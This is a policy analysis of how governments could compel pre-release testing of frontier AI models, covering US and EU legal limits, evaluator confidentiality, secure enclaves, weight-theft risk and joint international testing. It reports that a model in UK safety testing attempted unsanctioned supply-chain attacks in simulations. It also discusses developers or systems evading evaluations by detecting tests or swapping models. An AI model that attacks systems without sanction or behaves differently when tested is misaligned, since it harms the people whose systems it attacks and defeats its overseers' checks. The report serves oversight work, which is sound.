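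Making evaluators less dependent on companies usually makes them more dependent on government money, and making them less dependent on the government leaves them looking to companies or donors. A law can avoid some of this by dividing the powers over evaluators. It could set the levy that pays them, so that neither a company nor a minister can cut off an evaluator's funding. It could also require the regulator to assign evaluators by a published rule, with a random draw whenever at least two are qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and set a deadline for publishing results. These measures would not protect against a shortage of evaluators or a government that ignored the law.

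Obernolte's narrower bill would write CAISI into law. Transformer expects that this would help protect CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies currently has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, and Congress would still need to create one even if the bill passed.

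## Legal limits, trade secrets and the security of shared models

If Congress gave an agency the right to test unreleased models, a developer could object that the government has no power to demand this, or that giving more people access to a valuable and dangerous model makes theft more likely. The strength of these objections depends on the details of the law, such as where the model is kept, who may see it and who hears complaints.

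### What a president can do alone

The closest the United States has come to compulsory disclosure about frontier models was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the order required AI companies to report on their training, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. The order did not require any company to let officials run its model.

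At a U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina called the order's use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. The member argued that the Act exists to secure critical supplies in a war or emergency, and that AI is not a temporary emergency. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether this use was legal.

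Biden used one of the milder powers in the Defense Production Act, the Title VII authority to gather information from industry. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that this power is meant for inspecting companies' records and property to find weak points in supply chains, and that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly anywhere in the Act. Title I is stronger, because it lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and, at least on paper, make a company accept a contract.

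Under Title I, the government could fairly easily demand priority use of a model that is already on sale. Demanding a version without safeguards would be harder, because Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks a demand to retrain a model would look even more like an order for a new product. However, several developers already voluntarily give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards, so the government could argue that they do supply such a product and cannot refuse on that ground.

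Any of these demands could also fail under the major questions doctrine. When an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, courts expect it to show that Congress clearly granted that power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and the president's emergency economic powers among the most promising existing tools, but concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. Ball and Frazier dismiss the emergency economic powers altogether. Lutnick used export controls in June to stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers, but those controls do not by themselves let officials inspect a model that a company keeps in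 the United States.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, would extend the Defense Production Act only until 11 December 2026. Trump signed a bill extending various expiring programmes on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If the final text kept the draft's clause, most of the Act's powers will lapse on 11 December unless Congress renews them.

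### Inspection without a warrant

A clear statute would solve the problem of presidential power, but it would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and protects business premises and records as well as homes. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police inspect a vehicle junkyard without a warrant because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry. Even in such an industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve a substantial public interest, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion clearly enough to replace a warrant.

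The Court read this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, and police could arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck down the rule because owners could not first take their objections to a neutral decision-maker. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

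Frontier AI would be a doubtful fifth closely regulated industry, because laws aimed specifically at it are so new. California's took effect in January 2026. The scope of the warrant exception for such industries is still disputed. In *Johnson v. Smith*, a 2024 appeals court decision, Judge Hartz considered a Kansas law that lets inspectors enter a bird-dog trainer's homestead without a warrant and requires the owner to admit them within 30 minutes. In its amicus brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a district court applied the exception too broadly.

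Legislators can easily avoid this dispute by giving companies a chance to seek review before they must comply, which is usually all that a company outside the four industries is entitled to. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) applied this principle to a Texas law that let the state's attorney general demand to examine a company's records immediately. It agreed that the law, as it stood when the lower court ruled, violated the Fourth Amendment.

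The FRONTIER Act largely meets this requirement, since the government would have to go to court to punish a developer that refused its assessor. But the developer could owe up to $1 million for each day it refused. A judge might decide that fines this large deny the developer a real chance to object. Congress could avoid the problem by pausing the fines while a developer challenges the demand in good faith. The Fourth Amendment would probably apply even though the assessor is private, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

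### Trade secrets as property

The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to federal officials using and disclosing data it had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the government had taken them depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as secret, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law set out how officials could use the data, so a company that submitted data on those terms had no claim.

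If an access law sets out its terms in advance, the government would therefore have a fairly strong legal defense for applying it to future models. Confidential testing also takes much less from a company than publication does, because a trade secret remains secret when only a few testers have seen it and they are bound not to repeat it. The government's defense would be weaker if officials could publish what they learned or pass it to a competitor.

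The law is less settled for models that a developer never meant to sell. Monsanto received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, but a developer whose internal prototype was inspected would get nothing comparable. Even for models on sale, a developer could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. Because the Court told Monsanto to seek payment afterwards, a developer that won on this point would normally get compensation rather than an end to testing, though compensation for a leaked frontier model could be enormous.

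Embedded evaluators also raise the question of whether the government is taking property, because they occupy part of a company's premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land, but it distinguished this from ordinary health and safety inspections. A law that lets evaluators in to check for specific dangers would therefore be legally safer than one that gives them a general right to work on site.

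### Speech and private evaluators

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

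Requiring a developer to publish an assessment of its model's dangers is closer to the California case than requiring it to let a tester run the model, which does not force the developer to express an opinion. So on this issue an access mandate may be easier to defend than a disclosure law, even though disclosure is usually the milder measure.

Mandatory access would be harder to defend if models were speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, and on the distinction between code that communicates with people and code that only instructs a machine. They acknowledge that the case does not bind courts today.

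Demanding that a company retrain a model to remove its safeguards would raise a newer question. Rozenshtein suggests that if a company makes editorial choices when it trains a model, such a demand might force it to express values it rejects. Asking for an existing version without refusals largely avoids that problem. Requiring government approval before release raises a different problem, because the government would be stopping a company from publishing something. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedures, and they advise legislators to define what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

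A law that gives private evaluators government power could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a federal agency to rely on a private company's financial forecasts for a telephone subsidy programme because the agency kept the final decision. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a private body may enforce federal horse-racing rules.

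The FRONTIER Act resembles the telephone case more than the coal case, because its IVOs would assess and report, and only the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model. The legally riskiest design would make release depend on a private evaluator's approval that no official could overrule. The law is uncertain for designs between these two, and a developer would have an argument against one that let an IVO decide, in practice, what counted as adequate safety.

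### Limits in the European Union

Legislation already gives the Commission the power to demand access, so disputes are more likely to concern how it uses that power. EU measures must be proportionate, meaning they may go no further than their purpose requires. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), a case about competition inspections, the Court of Justice confirmed that companies are protected against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. A developer ordered to hand over its weights could argue that reading the model's activations through a controlled interface would have answered the same question.

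Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU binds officials to professional secrecy, which forbids them to disclose companies' secrets even after they leave their posts. The European Commission's implementing regulation extends this duty to the experts it appoints. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can ask a company to identify its secrets and justify each claim, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company does not answer. If the Commission rejects a claim, or decides that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission may then issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene.

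The regulation guarantees companies 21 days to reply to preliminary findings before a fine but sets no similar period before an access decision. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue first but does not have to. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an individual measure that would harm them, so a company might challenge an access decision made without warning. The decision would stay in force during the case unless the judges suspended it. The EU can therefore gain access to a model faster than an American agency that has to allow for review first, but it runs a greater risk that a court will later find the access unlawful.

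### What each side needs to hide

Confidentiality rules punish leaks, but the way evaluators get access determines how much can leak. Evaluators also have secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a "mutual privacy problem" as a situation in which the model's owner wants to keep private some of the information that the evaluator needs from it, and the evaluator wants to keep private some of the information that the owner needs in return.

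The developer wants to hide its weights, design and training data, which the evaluator would like to see. The evaluator wants to hide its test questions, but the developer wants to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within agreed limits. If the questions leak, they may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into training data in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves.

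Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars detected official tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signals, and then changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer usually knows when outsiders are testing, and it controls the system they are using, so it would not need to detect the test.

One argument for letting developers see the tests is that they could then give evaluators more help. Anthropic said after an early evaluation by the team that became METR that it could have helped more if it had known more about the team's approach. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from more information about the model instead, even if they sometimes spent time rediscovering what the developer already knew. Secrecy also matters more for some tests than for others.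 An investigation of a past incident may have no secret questions, whereas almost every question in a test of knowledge about nerve agents may need to be secret.

### Four ways to give access

| Arrangement | What evaluators can do | What a thief or insider could take | Who can see the secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model | Query it and, with extra tools, fine-tune it or read its activations | Dangerous answers, safeguard weaknesses and clues to the design | The developer, unless it keeps a promise not to look |
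| Evaluators work on the developer's premises | All of that, plus read documents, question staff and study internal systems | Anything people can remember or copy, including weights if controls fail | Usually the developer |
| Model runs in a sealed environment | Run tests that both sides have approved | Very little, unless the chip or software has a flaw | Only the evaluator, if the seal holds |
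| Evaluator receives the weights | Any test that its staff and computers can manage | The whole model, permanently | Only the evaluator |

Most outside evaluators use the first arrangement. Charnock and colleagues list protections already used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and logs of who opened which file. The evaluator is less well protected. Some developers offer not to retain what customers type, but an evaluator cannot check that they keep this promise. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test therefore ran OpenAI's o3 on "semi-private" questions and kept their fully private set back. The European Commission can have logging switched off, which makes the promise enforceable, but testers still cannot see whether the developer obeyed.

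Working on the premises suits questions about the company better than secret tests related to weapons. The developer can screen evaluators beforehand, keep their devices off its networks and require them to read documents in a supervised room. It has less control over what they remember. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer can also see tests run on its own computers as easily as tests run through a hosted interface.

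In the third arrangement, the evaluator's tests run on the model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Whoever rents the machine can turn it off but cannot see what is in the enclave.

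Each side may also want to hide some of its code, which makes it hard for the other to be sure that the code will not leak data. The system therefore checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send anything outside the enclave.

In 2024 the UK's institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried the idea using GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and secret questions. The run took under two hours after setup, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). By November 2026, Trask and colleagues had run Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on unpublished safety questions from the industry group MLCommons. They worked with AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, and did a second test with Singapore's institute. They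 put the extra computing at under 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

The trial also had limits. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, because Google would have had to replace too much of its own software. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's certificate. Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many machines working together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks this technology fourth in importance, stresses that it must protect questions, weights and answers at every stage, not just while the model is running.

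Another drawback of the sealed arrangement under a mandate is that a reluctant developer could object to each new test, because code runs only after both sides approve it. A tester who noticed something odd would have to submit more code and wait for approval. The method therefore works best for fixed sets of questions and poorly for the improvised probing that uncovers unexpected behaviour. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)* describes future chips that could also prove which model had taken a test and repeat the test at intervals during training, so that a developer could not quietly substitute a safer version.

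Giving an evaluator the weights, as Senator Warner's bill would require for the NSA, removes these obstacles if the evaluator has enough computing power. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep the evaluator's tests secret. They note that evaluators who do get weights tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as its employees.

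### Whether access makes theft more likely

The theft objection is strongest against this last arrangement. For example, if a developer had a 2% chance of having a model's weights stolen in a given year, and gave a copy to a less secure tester with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one copy would be stolen would rise to about 7% (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). An agency that held weights from five developers would also be a more attractive target than any one of them, because a single break-in could expose all five models. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, even under the voluntary framework.

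A skilled agency might protect weights better than a young company does, but it could still lose them. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the NSA. Like those tools, stolen weights could not be recalled.

The usual reply, that most tests do not require transferring the weights, is largely right. Developers can provide all three of Charnock and colleagues' access levels while keeping the weights on their own servers. Hosted access still carries some risk, because a thief who stole a tester's password could misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards, but the developer could notice the unusual activity and cancel the account. The risk of theft is therefore mainly a reason to refuse transfers of the weights, rather than all outside testing.

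Testing a model on the developer's own systems works less well when evaluators have good reason to hide their questions from the developer, as with classified weapons tests, or suspect that it has given them a different model from the one it uses. The government then has to choose between taking the weights, trusting the developer, and using an enclave technology that has not yet handled the largest models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that could see both sides' secrets, though the developer would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. For weapons tests, cleared staff from both sides could sometimes work together in a secure facility without anyone else receiving a copy of the model.

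Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a badly drafted mandate could weaken a model's security by giving evaluators too much bargaining power. A law could guard against this by making hosted or on-site access the default and requiring a written reason for any access that exposes the weights.

### What a careful statute would contain

Such a law would first name the dangers that evaluators may test for and bar them from using the model, or anything they learn about it, for any other purpose. This matters most for an agency such as the NSA, which could otherwise use an unreleased model in its own hacking operations. A clear purpose also helps in court, because it limits inspectors' discretion and makes it harder to claim that the government has taken a company's secrets for its own benefit.

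A confidentiality duty would cover private evaluators, contractors and officials, with penalties for deliberate disclosure, but it should not cover the evaluation's conclusion. The U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would let a company remove trade secrets, security details and certain other material from a public report, but the company would have to describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to settle a dispute over these redactions.

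The same bill's rules on liability for leaks are less careful. A developer could apparently still sue an IVO that leaked its trade secrets. But if thieves stole a model from a careless IVO and used it to kill people, the IVO's immunity might leave the victims without a claim. Congress could make an exception for losses that result from an evaluator's own security failures. But a small non-profit could not cover the loss of a frontier model, so the law would also need to set security standards, have evaluators checked against them before they receive anything, and require insurance.

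The bill exempts IVOs' reports and supporting materials from the federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask to see government documents. But state attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports too, and the exemption does not mention state records laws. A better clause would protect trade secrets wherever the report went, while still guaranteeing that the public could learn that a test took place, what it covered and what the evaluators concluded.

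Finally, the statute would need a fast way to settle disputes without delaying the rest of the evaluation. Suppose an agency asks a developer on 1 March for a version without safeguards, a way to read activations and a copy of the weights. The developer accepts the first two requests and objects to the third. The law could require it to provide the first two within three days, give it five days to bring its objection to a judge, and give the judge ten more to decide, with a technical adviser and a sealed file. The testers would start work by 4 March, and the dispute over the weights would end by 16 March. Fines for the disputed request would not build up in the meantime unless the judge found that the developer had objected only to cause delay.

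## When several governments want the same model

A fast dispute procedure helps a government only if that government can take the developer to court, and most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. These models can still do damage in other countries. An American company's agent got into the Australian health statistics portal in June, and Australia had no law that would have let its officials test the model. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, according to Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

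### What such a country can bargain with

A country without its own developers can make testing a condition of selling to its citizens. The EU has done this, and Australia wants to. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Australian government announced mandatory requirements on 10 November, which are not yet law. Frontier AI companies operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce these duties. Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so a company would lose much less by leaving it than by leaving the EU.

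Britain has instead relied on UK AISI's skill. Developers have usually given the institute access to their models because it finds flaws they want to fix. But a developer can accept this help only if its own government doesn't object. A country that relies on skill therefore also needs good relations with Washington, as Britain found in September 2026.

### The US request to go first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners, all in the United States. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

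OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, after the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests with its cyber classifiers turned off, the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Britain had therefore lost access to one company's newest model but not to OpenAI's.

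On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with the model first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic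 to withhold models from UK agency*.

The American reason makes some sense. A model that is good at finding software flaws is a danger to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them, and a government will want to protect its own systems first. But the United States and Britain use much of the same software, so British testers would often find flaws that American agencies also need to know about.

The White House asked only for first access, but that can leave other governments with no access before launch. If American agencies take the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and the company launches the next day, British testers get the model at the same time as its customers. The White House was making a request, not giving an order, but after Lutnick's order in June neither company had much reason to find out what would happen if it refused.

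The administration changed its mind within three weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

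UK AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it missed. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so Britain has regained fairly deep access as well as early access. It relied on diplomacy and the institute's reputation, and an ally with neither would probably have waited longer.

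### Britain's missing law

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, its government has not introduced a bill to do so, and no British law requires a developer to let UK AISI test a model.

Ministers have kept the option of legislation open without committing to it. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but noted that UK AISI already received recent frontier models before release. That argument looked weaker once Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world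 on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Burnham's statement on 30 November did not settle the matter. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. The one bill he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, regulates the organisations that attackers target, not the companies that train the models. It tightens the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

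The committee has also called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The bill would require developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Parliament would still have to decide whether UK AISI counted as an independent evaluator.

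Even that bill might not have helped in September. Anthropic had told UK AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so a duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. The committee wants its safeguards to apply during development too, but a British regulator would then be making demands about an American company's unreleased model. If Washington ordered the company not to comply, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. Britain has the most power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. A law that worked well only against DeepMind would give its competitors an advantage.

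### Separate, delegated or joint testing

Governments that want the same model can each test it, let one of them test it and accept the result, or test it together.

| Arrangement | What each government gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each tests for itself | Answers to its own questions | The developer does the same work several times |
| One tests and the others accept the result | A conclusion without the cost of reaching it | The others depend on the tester's priorities and candour |
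| They test together | Shared evidence and methods | They must agree on the tests and on who may see the results |

Suppose the United States, Britain and Australia each required 30 days of access to a model before its release. The developer would wait 90 days if the reviews ran one after another, 30 if they all ran at the same time, and 60 if the United States went first and the other two then ran their reviews together.

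Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so under a ninety-day process it would have released the newer model before the third government had finished with the older one.

Consecutive reviews take even longer when someone finds a problem. Suppose British testers start on day 30 and find a serious flaw on day 45, and the developer takes ten days to fix it. The Americans have already approved the version with the flaw. If every government insists on reviewing the new version, three more consecutive 30-day reviews will end on day 145. If the reviews were simultaneous, the British testers would find the flaw on day 15, the developer would fix it by day 25, and all three governments would finish reviewing the new version on day 55.

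Simultaneous testing still burdens the developer, because three teams want the same engineers in the same month and each needs accounts for a version of the model without safeguards. Governments could reduce the demand on engineers by sending the developer one common list of questions and asking separately only about matters specific to each government.

Testing by several institutes also makes a rare flaw more likely to be found. The institute in the earlier 30-day example had a 37% chance of missing such a flaw. If three institutes each ran as many independent trials, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about 5%. But if all three used the same public set of prompts, the second and third would learn little new. The institutes would also have to share their results, because otherwise each would still have a 37% chance of not learning about the flaw.

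Accepting one government's result gives up this benefit but suits countries with few testers. The Australian parliamentary committee on AI suggested a similar approach in its final report, according to Piper Alderman. Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access, and laboratories that train models abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. An Australian regulator could then rely on work done in London or Washington instead of sending its own staff to California.

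One institute can rely on another's results only if both interpret them the same way. The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science partly helps with this. It advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria when they compare models, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Two institutes that follow the guide could therefore get different scores for the same model, and a regulator would need to know how hard each had tried to get the best performance from it.

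The guide also leaves out tests of agents, which is a serious gap for Australia, since an agent caused its incident. UK AISI expects the Network to give agents particular attention in its next guidance. It also describes advice from the French institute, INESIA, that evaluators with limited resources should first be clear about which decision their work will inform, and for whom. A test designed for one government may not help another. UK AISI's tests, for instance, would not help a country worried about biased decisions in its welfare system.

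Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. The benchmark in the American framework is classified, and CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June. A foreign regulator that accepted an American review might have to defend a decision in court without having seen the evidence. Governments could cooperate more modestly by sharing the evidence from AI tests and making their own decisions. The EU and the United States similarly rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself which drugs to approve.

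Companies would then worry that what they told one government would lead to a fine from another. The Australian committee has proposed a partial solution for incident reports. Regulators could not use the information in a company's mandatory reports to punish it, but they could still investigate independently. A shared system would need the same protection in every country that received the reports.

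UK AISI and CAISI have shown that joint testing is possible, most recently with Kimi K3. Jointly testing an unreleased American model would need the consent of the company and, as events in September showed, of the White House. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey has called for more international cooperation on testing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. UK AISI would publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting in Miami. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and a compact on testing would achieve little without the United States, which has most of the closed models.

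China is not a member of the Network. Its main official link with American AI policy is the dialogue that Washington announced after a summit in September, along with a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel lets the two governments warn each other after something has gone wrong, but it does not let them test each other's models. Other countries are not part of it, so an Australian agency would depend on one of the two governments, or on the company, to pass a warning on.

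### Late launches and models that nobody can recall

If one country requires 30 days of access to a model before release and other countries do not, a developer can launch on time elsewhere and release the model in that country a month later. The country's testers would then be examining a model that attackers abroad were already using and its own defenders did not yet have.

A company might also choose not to release its model in a country that requires testing. In 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release a forthcoming Llama model in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection, so this is only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to compulsory testing. Withholding the model would not protect the country's residents from it, because an agent can attack websites in countries where it isn't sold. The OpenAI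 agent in the Australian case did not need Australian customers. Smaller countries therefore have a reason to adopt the same testing period as larger ones and run it at the same time.

Open-weight models avoid most of the arguments over which institute tests first, because every institute can test them on the day of release. But no government can withdraw them afterwards, so the country with the loosest rules on publishing weights in effect decides for the rest. The British committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among the ten gaps it identifies, and warns that cheap Chinese models could become widely embedded in the economy. A British access law would not stop a Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model.

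Strict control of closed models may also push other countries towards open ones. RUSI expects American restrictions to make countries in the Global South more reluctant to rely on closed models. It notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. Cost matters too, so many of these customers might have chosen open models anyway. Still, a government that relies on a downloaded model can keep using it whatever Washington decides. Anthropic's foreign customers could not do this in June.
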